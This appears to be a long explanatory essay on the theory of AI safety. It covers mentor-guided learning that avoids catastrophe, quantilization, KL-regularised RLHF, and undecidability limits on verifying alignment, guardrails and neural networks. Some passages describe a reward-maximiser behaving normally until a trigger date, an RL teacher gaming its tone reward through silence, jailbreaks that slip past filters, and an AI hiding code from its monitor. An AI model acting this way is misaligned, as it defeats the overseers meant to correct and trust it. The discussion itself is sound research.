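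Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study a machine that faces T situations in turn. In each one it either acts or asks the mentor, who shows it what she would do. The payoff μ of an act is the probability of getting through that round without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. A catastrophe here is any irreparable harm, such as a serious medical error. The chance of avoiding one throughout is the product

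μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T.

The machine's regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the machine's own. If the mentor would certainly have avoided catastrophe and the machine has a 90 per cent chance of doing so, the machine's regret is 0.1.

Ordinary learning theory adds up a learner's losses and counts the learner as successful if its average loss per round shrinks towards zero. Suppose a dispensing machine makes √T mistakes in T prescriptions, and each mistake has a 1 per cent chance of killing the patient. In 10,000 prescriptions it makes 100 mistakes, and the chance of at least one death is 63 per cent. In a million prescriptions it makes 1,000 mistakes. Its error rate has fallen from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, but the chance of at least one death has risen to 99.996 per cent.

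Plaut and colleagues therefore want the total regret to approach zero as T, the length of the whole job, grows. The chance that a catastrophe has happened can't fall during a job, but it can be lower for a longer job than for a shorter one. If the designers know T in advance, they can make a machine with a longer job more cautious from the first day.

The machine never observes the payoffs, since in reality people see whether a patient died and not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers, so it needs some reason to apply an answer to a different patient. The paper assumes what it calls local generalisation:

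extra risk from using the mentor's answer for x′ in situation x ≤ L × distance between x and x′

Suppose the pharmacist has chosen a dose for a child who weighs 20 kg, and L is 0.001 per kilogram. For a child who weighs 20.1 kg, the same dose adds at most 1 in 10,000 to the risk.

### When a few questions are not enough

Even if this assumption is true and the mentor never causes a catastrophe, it can still be almost certain that the machine will cause one. Plaut and colleagues proved that if the share of rounds in which a machine asks the mentor for help goes to zero, its worst-case regret goes to 1.

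The worst-case construction represents each situation as a number between 0 and 1 and divides that range into equal sections. The machine has two actions available, and a separate coin toss for each section decides which one is perfectly safe there. An answer in one section therefore gives the machine no information about the others, and it has to guess in any section where it hasn't asked. The wrong action is harmless at the edges of a section and most dangerous in the middle, where its risk is as high as local generalisation permits.

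The machine does worst with an intermediate number of sections. If there are few, it can ask once in each, and if there are a great many, each is so narrow that a wrong guess does little harm. Suppose L is 1, and the machine meets a million situations, spread evenly over the range, and asks 1,000 questions.

| Sections | Wrong guesses | Average risk of a wrong guess | Chance of avoiding catastrophe |
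|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | None | 1 in 4,000 | 100% |
| 10,000 | 450,000 | 1 in 40,000 | 0.001% |
| 100,000 | 495,000 | 1 in 400,000 | 29% |
| 1 million | 500,000 | 1 in 4 million | 88% |

If the share of questions falls to zero, however slowly, the machine will fail for some number of sections once the job is long enough. But the mentor in this proof is unusual, like a pharmacist who gives one drug to patients who weigh 61.2 kg, another at 61.3 kg and the first again at 61.4 kg, with no pattern to the changes. Anybody would find it hard to learn from such a pharmacist.

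### When the mentor's rule can be learned

A learner has a much better chance of avoiding irreversible mistakes if the mentor's policy comes from a class that a machine could learn in the ordinary way. A standard measure of how hard a class is to learn is its VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class contains every possible combination of answers. For example, a rule might give a child's dose below some weight and an adult's dose above it. The class of all such rules has a VC dimension of 1, because none of them gives the adult's dose to the lighter of two patients and the child's dose to the heavier. The class of mentors in the impossibility proof has infinite VC dimension, because the number of sections grows without limit.

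Plaut and colleagues proved that a machine can bring both its regret and its rate of asking towards zero if the VC dimension is finite and the situations are not too concentrated. Without the second assumption, an adversary could keep sending patients whose weights lie exactly where the machine is unsure of the cut-off. Classes with finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter condition than finite VC dimension, don't need that assumption.

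The machine in the proof has two parts. One part learns the mentor's policy by a standard method called Hedge, which keeps the number of mistakes small. It gives each candidate policy a weight. At random moments it asks the mentor what to do, then reduces the weights of the candidates that got the answer wrong. At other times it picks a candidate at random, favouring those with higher weights, and proposes that candidate's action.

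The other part keeps each mistake cheap. Before the machine acts, it checks whether the mentor has already given the proposed answer in a situation within some distance r of the present one. If she hasn't, it asks. By local generalisation, an act that passes this check adds at most L × r to the risk, so

regret ≤ number of mistakes × L × r.

If the machine makes 100 mistakes in a million prescriptions, and r is 0.1 kg and L is 0.001, then its total added risk is at most 1 per cent. A smaller r reduces the risk, but more situations then count as unfamiliar. The hard part of the proof is to show that the machine can make r small enough without asking all the time.

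The proof depends on local generalisation as well as on a learnable policy. If every departure from the mentor's choice were fatal, the machine would have to avoid every mistake. Plaut and colleagues show that this is impossible even with a finite VC dimension and well-spread situations.

### When earlier acts change later situations

So far we have compared what the machine and the mentor would do in the situations the machine meets. This comparison overlooks the damage a machine does by getting into bad situations. If it orders too few antibiotics in the autumn, the shelves are empty in January, and even the pharmacist couldn't serve the patients well.

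*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) compares the machine's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. Each round now earns a reward between 0 and 1, some changes are permanent, and nobody resets the machine. If the machine's first action traps it in a state with no rewards, while the mentor's would have led to full reward in every later round, the machine finishes T rounds with T − 1 less reward than the mentor.

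The proof builds the machine in stages. It starts with any good algorithm that learns by seeing the right answer in every round, and shows that the algorithm still learns if it sees the answer only in randomly chosen rounds. It then adds the check for unfamiliar situations, which makes the machine avoid catastrophe. Finally, it shows that a machine that avoids catastrophe in this sense also gets nearly as much reward as the mentor.

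The last stage works because the earlier result holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation, so "catastrophe" can mean any lasting departure from the course the mentor would have taken. If the machine's total regret in avoiding catastrophe over T rounds is at most R, it loses at most (T + 1) × R in reward. R goes to zero as T grows, so the average loss per round does too, although the total loss may still grow.

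The bound on questions is weak when situations are complicated. If it takes n numbers to describe a patient, the bound on the share of rounds in which the machine asks is T to the power −1/(2n + 2), ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Numbers that describe a patient | Share in a job of a million prescriptions | Share in a job of a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 18% | 7% |
| 10 | 53% | 39% |

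These are upper limits, and a machine that began with the pharmacist's past records might need far fewer questions. But the total grows because it takes at least several hundred questions to have an answer within 0.1 kg of every weight up to 100 kg, and each further number multiplies the total by a similar factor.

Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It must know the class of policies in advance, observe everything relevant about its situation, and measure perfectly how similar two situations are. They give the example of spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray, which usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, the algorithm would have to treat the two as very different. Building a reliable detector of unfamiliar situations is a major open problem.

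### An imitator that underestimates

A machine can also decide when to ask by comparing hypotheses about the mentor. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) designed an imitator for settings that never restart, such as driving when there is only one car. The imitator keeps a list of policies the mentor might be following and updates their probabilities as it watches her. It discards improbable policies using the same rule and threshold α as the Bayesian guardrail described earlier. It then takes each action with the lowest probability that any remaining policy assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks the mentor with the probability left over.

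Suppose three hypotheses remain about how the pharmacist treats a certain kind of headache.

| | Paracetamol | Ibuprofen | Phone the doctor | Ask the pharmacist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 70% | 20% | 10% | |
| Hypothesis B | 60% | 40% | 0% | |
| Hypothesis C | 50% | 30% | 20% | |
| What the machine does | 50% | 20% | 0% | 30% |

The machine never phones the doctor on its own, because hypothesis B implies that the pharmacist never would. If hypothesis A is true, patients get ibuprofen 26 per cent of the time (20 per cent from the machine and 6 per cent from the pharmacist when the machine asks her), compared with 20 per cent without the machine. In general, if the machine asks with probability θ and the true policy is among those it has kept, no action is more than 1 + θ times as likely as it would be under the mentor alone.

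Over many steps these factors multiply, so the result depends on how quickly the questions become rare. Cohen and colleagues proved that the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

s = (number of actions) × (24/w + 12) / α³,

where w is the probability that the machine gave the true policy at the start. The machine may go on asking for ever, but less and less often. As with the guardrail, the true policy will probably stay on the list throughout if α is far below w.

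The result that matters most for safety concerns events that would be rare if the mentor were in charge. Take an event that has probability b under the mentor during the first t steps. As long as the machine keeps the true policy on its list, the event's probability under the machine is at most about

t² × s / (ln(t² × s / 27b))³,

leaving out a small correction that makes the bound slightly weaker. The bound falls to zero as b does, so an event that the mentor would never cause has no chance of happening. Unlike most results in learning theory, this one doesn't assume any limit on how bad the event is.

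However, the bound is extremely weak for events that are merely rare. When the machine chooses between two actions for 1,000 steps, with w at 0.5 and α at 0.01, the formula gives a probability below 1 only if b is less than about 1 in 10 to the power 21,000. The bound is therefore useless even for a mistake that the pharmacist makes once in a billion years. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the dependence on α and w is a weakness and don't know whether a better proof could remove it.

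The imitator did much better in the paper's small simulation. A travel agent recommended restaurants to three fussy clients, who left if the recommendations clearly didn't match their tastes. The imitator considered about half a million policies she might be following. In 20 runs of roughly 12,000 recommendations each, it asked her an average of about 490 times per run, and no client left.

In that simulation the true policy was on the list from the start, as the theorems require. Cohen and colleagues accept that this will often be unrealistic. They think a policy close to the true one might be enough but haven't proved it. The designers also have to choose α well below w, which means estimating the probability their machine assigns to a policy they can't write down.

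### Doing better than the mentor

An imitator can at best match the pharmacist, and people usually want machines that improve on human performance. Kosoy proved that a learner can sometimes outperform its mentor while taking only actions the mentor might take. The proof assumes that the mentor never enters a trap and, in every state, has at least a small probability of taking the best long-term action. The mentor may otherwise choose badly. The pharmacist would meet these conditions if she picked at random among three safe hay fever tablets, although patients would do better if she always gave the most effective one.

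Kosoy's machine has a list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the mentor. It picks one at random, weighted by current probability, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor might take the same action under every hypothesis that is still plausible. If so, the action must be safe, because she never enters traps. If not, the machine lets her act and learns from what she does. It can therefore try all three tablets and settle on the best.

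If the machine's planning horizon becomes 10,000 times as long, the bound on its average loss falls to a tenth and the bound on the number of questions rises tenfold. These bounds have large constants, including a factor of 1,000 when there are 100 hypotheses. The proof assumes that the numbers of hypotheses, states and actions are finite and that one of the hypotheses is true.

The method doesn't help if the best treatment is one the pharmacist would never give. Her behaviour can't show whether she never gives a drug because it would kill the patient or because nobody has thought of using it. A machine that tried the drug would take the same risk as in choosing between two unlabelled bottles.

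Knowing which outcomes the mentor regards as catastrophic and which as merely undesirable would help a learner. Hanslope and Aitchison (2023), in *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events*, tried to infer this from how careful people are. Their player crossed a small grid beside a cliff and could give up some reward to move more precisely. A standard method that didn't use information about the player's care greatly underestimated the penalty for falling, even after 10,000 simulated runs. With that information, the learner captured the penalty's severity from ten games played by one of the researchers. However, this approach works only for dangers the person already knows about.

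Another compromise is quantilization, which Taylor investigated in 2016. Suppose a machine has a good model of the mentor's policy and its own way of scoring actions. A quantilizer considers everything the mentor might do, ranks it by score, and chooses at random from the best share q, in proportion to how likely the mentor is to do each thing. The selected actions had a total probability of q and now have a total of 1, so each has become 1/q times as likely. Therefore,

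risk with the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × risk with the mentor.

If q is 0.01 and the mentor's chance of a fatal act is one in a million, the machine's chance is at most one in ten thousand. This holds even if the fatal act is wrongly given the highest score. With a smaller q the machine can find better actions, but the protection weakens, and it disappears when q is one in a million.

The increase in risk applies to every choice. If the machine makes 1,000 independent choices this way, its chance of a fatal act could be nearly 10 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for the mentor. The risk being multiplied is also that of the policy the machine samples from, which may be much higher than the mentor's if that policy is a learned imitation.

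### Why staying close to an imitator can fail

Companies use a related safeguard in RLHF, penalising the language model for departing from its base model, which has only learned to predict human text. The penalty is usually the KL divergence between the two, which measures how much evidence the model's output gives, on average, that it didn't come from the base model. If the allowed divergence is large enough, the model can always produce a behaviour that the base model rarely produces. A limit of 10 units (nats) is enough for any behaviour the base model would produce at least once in 22,000 attempts.

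Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this safeguard becomes unreliable when the base model only imitates people and the optimiser is powerful. Suppose the pharmacist would never sell a certain pill without a prescription. An imitator that hasn't seen enough to rule out such a sale might give it a probability of 1 in 1,000. A machine that copied the imitator exactly would have zero KL divergence from it but infinite KL divergence from the pharmacist.

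Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every policy a computer could follow and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Under one policy, the pharmacist is always careful. Under another, she is careful until the first prescription dated 2030 and then does whatever maximises the shop's takings. Both policies fit all records before 2030 equally well, so those records can't change their relative weights. If the second policy's program is 40 bits longer, its weight stays at least 2⁻⁴⁰ times that of the first.

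A machine that maximises takings can exploit this by behaving normally until 2030 and then changing its behaviour. The change adds at most about 40 bits, or 28 nats, of KL divergence in total, however long the machine then carries on. The theorem applies to any simple event that hasn't happened before, and to any reward that is simple to describe.

More training data rules out such events very slowly. Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions after collecting enormous amounts of data.

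No real imitator works like this, so they also tested a language model, Mixtral. They trained a copy to play a teacher, while the original Mixtral played the student. The teacher received a high reward when a program rated the student's replies as positive in tone. Each conversation had a fixed limit on total KL divergence.

With an allowance of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and the program gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The teacher used much of its allowance on its first few silences. Later silences used little, because the base model assigns a high probability to a silent conversation staying silent. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more replies. With 10 nats, the teacher used nearly all its allowance on the same strategy but had only moderate success.

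GPT-3.5 compared transcripts and rated the original model's teaching above the 20-nat teacher's in 89 per cent of cases and above the 10-nat teacher's in 85 per cent. The effect was no weaker in longer conversations with the same allowance. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20. A limit on the average divergence per word can therefore be misleading, because one early departure may determine everything that follows.

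Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one human teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student with silence. If they are right, the trained model had moved further from human behaviour than from the imitation of it. A silent teacher isn't a catastrophe, and the experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory. In particular, it doesn't show that the best-scoring strategies are simple in general, although silence was.

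Replacing KL divergence with another measure of distance can weaken the protection. If the designers instead limit the total probability that the machine may move between actions to, say, 1 per cent, the machine moves the full 1 per cent to whichever action scores highest, even if the mentor would never take it. A limit on KL divergence at least rules out any action with exactly zero probability under the base policy.

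Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the rule "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do", by measuring the machine's divergence from the conservative imitator. As long as the true policy stays on that imitator's list, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the mentor does. A machine that stays within the divergence limit for the imitator therefore also stays within it for the mentor, and can't do anything she would never do.

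Nobody has found a practical way to compute such an imitator. An ensemble of networks might approximate it, but the researchers are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, because every network might miss the same hypothesis. They expect the method to allow performance somewhat above human level, but not the best a machine could achieve.

### A safe, available and comprehensible mentor

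All these bounds compare the machine with its mentor, so a machine that meets them may be no safer than the mentor. If a pharmacist would probably kill a patient at some point during the job, a machine trained with her as its mentor probably would too, even with zero regret. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if nobody can perform a high-stakes task with near-perfect safety, it may be better not to give the task to AI at all. Kosoy makes a stricter assumption, that the mentor never enters a trap.

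With ten numbers to describe each patient, the bound in the table allows the machine to ask more than 500,000 questions in a million prescriptions, and the pharmacist might as well do the work herself. She must also answer before the machine acts, so if she is tired, rushed or asleep, it needs something safe to do in the meantime. A patient having a severe allergic reaction may not be able to wait. Plaut and colleagues hope that machines might learn caution from bad but not catastrophic experiences, without a mentor, as people do after food poisoning, but their model doesn't cover this.

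To use the pharmacist's answers, the machine needs either a list of hypotheses that includes her policy, or both a class of policies that contains it and a reliable way to tell which situations are alike. The bound on rare events also requires the world to respond to an action in the same way whoever chooses it. The bound would not apply if patients followed the pharmacist's advice about a dangerous drug but ignored the same advice from a machine.

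Finally, the mentor has to know what is safe. Pharmacists know which common drugs are dangerous together because the combinations have already harmed patients. A system powerful enough for the first-critical-try argument to apply would have options that no person has ever had. It might recognise that its situation was unfamiliar and ask the mentor for help, but the mentor would also be guessing.

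## Whether any procedure could decide that a system is aligned

If people can't guide a machine safely while it works, they might try to check it before it starts. But nobody can write a tool that reads the code of any dispensing machine and always reports correctly whether that machine will ever release a lethal dose. Mathematicians understood why long before anyone worried about AI alignment. Several researchers have concluded that nobody can verify alignment, contain a superintelligence or build reliable guardrails, but most of their theorems are narrower than those conclusions.

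### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Imagine a dispensing machine with a very short program that checks whether each even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. If it finds one that isn't, the machine releases a lethal dose. The machine is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so certifying it as safe would prove the conjecture. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, uses a program of this kind and notes that there is no known counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸. He tested his version for up to a million steps and found no unsafe behaviour.

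This example shows only that some programs are hard to check today. The halting problem is the task of deciding, for any program, whether it will eventually stop, and no method can do this for every program. If someone had a checker that always got this right, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code, then stops if the checker predicts it will run for ever and runs for ever if the checker predicts it will stop. The checker would be wrong about this program either way, so a perfect checker can't exist.

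A perfect safety checker can't exist, because it would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. For any program Q, we could build a drug-dispensing machine that runs Q without dispensing anything, then releases a lethal dose once Q finishes. The machine is dangerous exactly when Q halts, so a checker that could always tell whether such a machine is dangerous could also tell whether any program halts.

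Henry Gordon Rice proved the general theorem in 1953: if a property depends only on what programs compute, and some programs have it while others don't, no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has that property. Rice's theorem concerns the results that programs return, but a program could poison someone and never return a result. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) therefore restates the theorem for the actions that programs take. The theorem doesn't cover questions about the code itself, such as how long it is. It also doesn't cover whether a program releases a lethal dose within 1,000 steps, which anyone can find out by simulating those steps.

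### From programs to AI systems

The best-known application to AI is *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which Alfonseca and colleagues published in 2021 in the peer-reviewed *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. They argue that a superintelligence would be general enough to run any program, so ensuring its safety would mean ensuring the safety of any program it might run. Their proof uses harm to people in place of our lethal dose. It shows that no procedure can judge every program correctly, which is less than the title claims. For example, people can contain a dispensing machine by disconnecting it from the drugs, whatever its program would do.

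In a single-author preprint, Pérez-Acle shows that it is harder to confirm that a machine obeys a prohibition than that it breaks one. If a machine is going to release a lethal dose, someone who runs it for long enough will see it happen. But no method can eventually confirm every safe machine as safe, because a machine that hasn't released a lethal dose so far may release one at the next step. If the requirement is instead that every customer eventually gets an answer, no method can confirm all the machines that comply, and none can confirm all those that don't. A customer who is still waiting may get an answer in a minute, and a machine that has answered one customer may not answer the next.

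In general, evidence can confirm every machine that meets a requirement about visible behaviour only if a finite record of each machine's behaviour is enough to show that it complies. Pérez-Acle suggests writing requirements so that they can be confirmed this way where possible. For example, an observer can confirm that a machine prints the allergy record before it fills a given test prescription.

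He also shows how to build a safe program that a given set of rules can't certify. The program searches for a proof, under those rules, that it is safe, and releases a lethal dose if it finds one. If the rules never certify a dangerous program, the search never succeeds and the dose is never released. Anyone who trusts the rules can therefore see that the program is safe, even though the rules can't certify it. The program is only slightly longer than the code that applies the rules.

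In another single-author preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) extends the argument to systems that rewrite themselves. He argues that no algorithm can always tell whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after its next modification. Suppose a harmless machine will replace its program tonight with one that runs the program Q and then releases a lethal dose. The new program is safe only if Q never stops. Gumbau Mezquita adds that a second AI can't solve the problem by supervising the first, because an adequate supervisor would be just as hard to verify.

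The title's claim depends on Gumbau Mezquita's definition of AGI as a system that can run any program and modify itself without restriction. A machine that installs only changes that come with a checked proof, as Tegmark and Omohundro propose, is more restricted. Gumbau Mezquita replies that every such safeguard reduces generality, speed or exactness. He also accepts that an algorithm can check one fixed, finite system at one moment.

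### The guardrail proof

Guardrails are filters and rules that stop an AI system from answering forbidden requests. In June 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a proof that one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev, had published in the peer-reviewed journal *IEEE Security & Privacy*. According to NIST, he showed that there is "no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts".

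*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The proof uses the Kolmogorov complexity of a prompt, which is the length of the shortest program that prints it. For a large number n, the statement "no program of n bits or fewer prints the prompt x" is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts, because there are infinitely many forbidden prompts and only finitely many programs that short.

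Suppose a checker could prove the statement for some forbidden prompt. A program could then search through the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and print the first prompt for which it found a proof. The program would need a fixed amount of code plus about log₂ n bits to write down n. If the fixed code takes 5,000 bits and n is a million, the program takes about 5,020 bits. But it would have printed a prompt that no program of a million bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction. So the checker can't prove the statement for any forbidden prompt.

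Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy doesn't follow from the proof. The unprovable truth is about how far a prompt can be compressed, and a guardrail can block a prompt without that information. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot must refuse every message that contains the word "morphine". There are infinitely many such messages, so the theorem applies to them, but a trivial filter blocks them all. The proof even assumes that a program can recognise forbidden prompts, since its search goes through them one by one. Vassilev offers another theorem for real systems, which limit prompt length. But with such a limit, a complete list of the forbidden prompts would in principle be a perfect filter, although nobody could compile it.

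His practical advice is to keep looking for new attacks, update the guardrails and limit the damage when one fails. Past attacks support this advice even without the theorem. Attackers have got past filters by wrapping requests in fiction or drawing forbidden words with keyboard symbols.

In their technical report, Amer and colleagues prove a result closer to what NIST announced. If a language model can produce every possible text, a filter can block all forbidden outputs and pass all others if and only if some algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden. An algorithm can check a text for banned phrases, but none can decide for every program whether it would ever release a lethal dose. Any filter that blocks all the programs that would do so must therefore also block infinitely many harmless ones. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) adds that no finite blacklist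 can block every dangerous program, because there are infinitely many of them.

These theorems are about combining safety with usefulness, because a filter that blocks everything never lets a forbidden output through. They don't imply that errors are common. If outputs arrive with fixed probabilities, a finite set of texts accounts for 99.9 per cent of them. A filter could pass the permitted texts in that set and block everything else. It would never pass a forbidden output, and would wrongly block a permitted one at most 0.1 per cent of the time. Amer and colleagues show that such a filter exists for every policy, but that no single algorithm could build one for each policy.

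### Programs built to be provable

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge soon replied to Alfonseca and colleagues. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) mainly argues that Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works for every program, while engineers want to know about particular ones. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but mathematicians have still proved Pythagoras' theorem. Engineers can also write a program so that its behaviour is easier to prove, as they did with the dose check at the dispensing hatch.

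CSER notes that Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that a superintelligence might run arbitrary programs in unpredictable ways. It replies that designers could build a system that doesn't, since the problems people want to solve aren't arbitrary. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, but people have reasons for what they calculate.

This reply is logically sound, but it shows only that a provable AI is possible. CSER itself warns that complex programs may remain unpredictable in practice. Current agents also routinely write and run new programs, so a ban on running arbitrary code would be a bigger limitation now than it seemed in 2021.

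The dose check would work even on the Goldbach program, although nobody knows whether that program will ever order a lethal dose. Amer and colleagues prove more generally that a monitor can exactly enforce a ban on specified actions if it sees every action and can stop each one. The guarantee doesn't cover harm that depends on what happens to a text after delivery. If the machine sends a new program to the hospital's computers, for example, the monitor has to judge that program in advance, and Rice's theorem applies again.

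### Machines that must stop

Melo and colleagues propose to escape undecidability by building AI systems that always halt. If a machine always halts and has only finitely many possible inputs, a checker can try them all. Halting alone isn't enough if the inputs are unlimited. Consider a machine that reads an even number above 2 from a prescription, checks whether it is the sum of two primes, and releases a lethal dose if it isn't. The machine always halts, but if the number can be arbitrarily large, deciding whether the machine is safe on every input means settling Goldbach's conjecture. Pérez-Acle says that Melo and colleagues study systems with inputs of a fixed length, which removes this problem.

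Gumbau Mezquita objects that their restriction makes only one finite system decidable at a time. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can confirm every statement that is true of all finite systems, and a self-modifying AI might turn into any of these systems. This is a good objection if the AI can grow without limit. But if each new version must fit in the same memory and halt within the same time, there are only finitely many possible versions, and a checker could in principle examine them all.

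In practice, checking a finite computer would take far too long, because even a small memory has an enormous number of possible states. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), an earlier version of the proposal, acknowledges that the check would require a much bigger computer. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right about programs with m bits of memory needs on the order of 2ᵐ steps for some of them. If m is 100, that would take about 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second.

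A time limit doesn't make checking faster than running the program. Suppose the question is only whether a program releases a lethal dose within T steps. A program can run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker finishes early enough for the program to do this within T steps, its prediction is wrong. Pérez-Acle built such programs for limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. A checker that simulated each program for half the limit was wrong every time, while one that simulated it for the whole limit was always right.

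### The cost of checking a finite network

A trained neural network of fixed size, with inputs of limited length and numbers of limited precision, is a finite system. People can therefore decide in principle whether it ever does something forbidden, and the remaining difficulty is the time and memory this takes. Computer scientists sort problems into complexity classes by how fast these requirements grow with the size of the problem.

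In 2017, Katz and colleagues proved that checking even simple properties of networks built from ReLU units is NP-complete. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that input is positive and zero otherwise. If we fix which units output zero, the network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to check. But a network with 10 units can have up to 1,024 combinations of zero and nonzero units, and one with 300 units can have up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

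A clever method can skip many input patterns, but it probably can't be fast for every network. Someone could build a network that orders a lethal dose only if the yes-or-no entries on a prescription solve a logic puzzle. A method that quickly checked every network would also quickly solve every puzzle of this kind, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, can be harder still to check. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves that, for one class of transformers, deciding whether two of them always give the same answer is EXPSPACE-complete. In this class, each attention unit looks at exactly one position in the text, whereas the units in ordinary language models blend information from many.

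| Question | Class | What this means |
|---|---|---|
| Can a ReLU network violate a simple property? | NP-complete | A violation is quick to confirm, but no known method finds one quickly in every case |
| Does a finite-state system obey a rule written in a standard logic of time? | PSPACE-complete | Memory needs grow moderately, but no known method is fast in every case |
| Do two transformers of the restricted class always agree? | EXPSPACE-complete | In some cases, the memory needed grows exponentially with the size of the transformers |
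| Will an arbitrary program ever release a lethal dose? | Undecidable | No method is right about every program |

Two single-author preprints apply such results to alignment. According to Großmann, Agarwal's *No certificate for alignment* (2026) shows that checking an alignment property over all inputs is NP-hard for simple feed-forward networks and undecidable for systems that can run any program. Neither result rules out a certificate for a particular system. For example, a network whose orders all pass through the dose check has a certificate, at least for single doses.

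*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) makes the much stronger claim that alignment by machine learning rests on a logical contradiction. Yao argues that people use machine learning because they can't list every rule, but that to teach a machine a safety rule they would need examples covering every case, and so would need the list after all. However, a pharmacist can recognise a dangerous prescription without being able to list every dangerous prescription, and a machine may generalise from her judgements. It may also generalise badly, which makes the method risky but not logically contradictory.

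Yao also claims that checking safety is coNP-complete. A computer can always solve such a problem given enough time, so checking would be slow but possible. Yao further claims that safe policies have measure zero, which means a policy chosen at random would almost certainly be unsafe. This would not rule out building a safe policy on purpose, just as anyone can draw a line through the origin of a graph even though such lines have measure zero among all straight lines. Yao wrote in June 2025 that a computer check of the main proofs was still in progress.

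### Hard cases and typical cases

These worst-case results show that, for some systems, any method will be slow, be wrong or give no answer. They don't show that those systems are common or that a particular system is one of them. Engineers have successfully checked hardware and software for decades by solving PSPACE-complete problems. Katz and colleagues proved their hardness result in the same paper that introduced Reluplex, a tool they described as efficient for verifying neural networks.

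Pérez-Acle tried to measure how often hard cases arise by chance. He generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, and 1.6 per cent of those he could classify were unsafe. Testing for only 8 steps missed 30 per cent of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, but testing for 128 steps missed no unsafe programs of any length. He warns that these figures aren't estimates of how real agents behave, because people don't write useful software by choosing instructions at random.

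The worst case matters much more if someone is looking for it. An attacker may search for an input that a filter can't classify, and an AI with a hidden aim might write code that its monitor can't analyse. Großmann cites Ball and colleagues (2026), who construct language models for which no efficient filter can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Amer and colleagues note that this result depends on cryptographic assumptions.

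A gatekeeper can guard against such tricks by rejecting every program that it can't prove safe. The verifier for eBPF, a system that lets people add small programs to the core of an operating system, works this way. But this method also rejects some safe programs. In an exercise with tiny machines, Pérez-Acle admitted only those that contained no forbidden action. This rule admitted 72 per cent of the safe machines with three states, but only 47 per cent of those with five. A strict gatekeeper would probably reject nearly all of today's large neural networks, because training doesn't produce a proof that the network is safe.

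## What can be proved about the objective of a trained network

Researchers can sometimes prove things about a trained network, although training itself doesn't produce a proof. The difficulty depends on the claim. If a neural network runs the pharmacist's dispensing machine, she might want to know four things about the network.

| Claim | In the pharmacy | What a proof must cover |
|---|---|---|
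| The output stays within limits on a small region of inputs | The dose is at most 350 mg for every child who weighs between 20 and 30 kg | Every input in the region |
| Average accuracy is high | The machine picks the right drug for at least 99% of prescriptions | How often each input occurs, and how the network responds to it |
| The network never produces a certain kind of output | No message to a patient recommends a lethal dose | Every possible input, with a definition of the forbidden outputs |
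| The network pursues a given objective | The machine aims at patients' health and not at the shop's takings | Situations that nobody has thought of, with a definition of "pursues" |

The claims are ordered roughly from easiest to hardest to prove. The dose check at the hatch makes it easy to prove that the machine never orders more than the maximum dose, because the proof doesn't depend on the network.

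### Bounding the output on a region

A network verifier starts with a range of inputs and works out the range of values that each layer can produce, one layer at a time. Suppose a network with two neurons sets a child's dose in milligrams from her weight w in kilograms:

h₁ = max(0, w − 10)

h₂ = max(0, w − 25)

dose = 20 × h₁ − 20 × h₂

The pharmacist wants a proof that no child between 20 and 30 kg gets more than 350 mg.

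| | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 20 | 30 |
| h₁ | 10 | 20 |
| h₂ | 0 | 5 |
| Dose, calculated from these ranges | 20 × 10 − 20 × 5 = 100 | 20 × 20 − 20 × 0 = 400 |
| Dose in reality | 200 | 300 |

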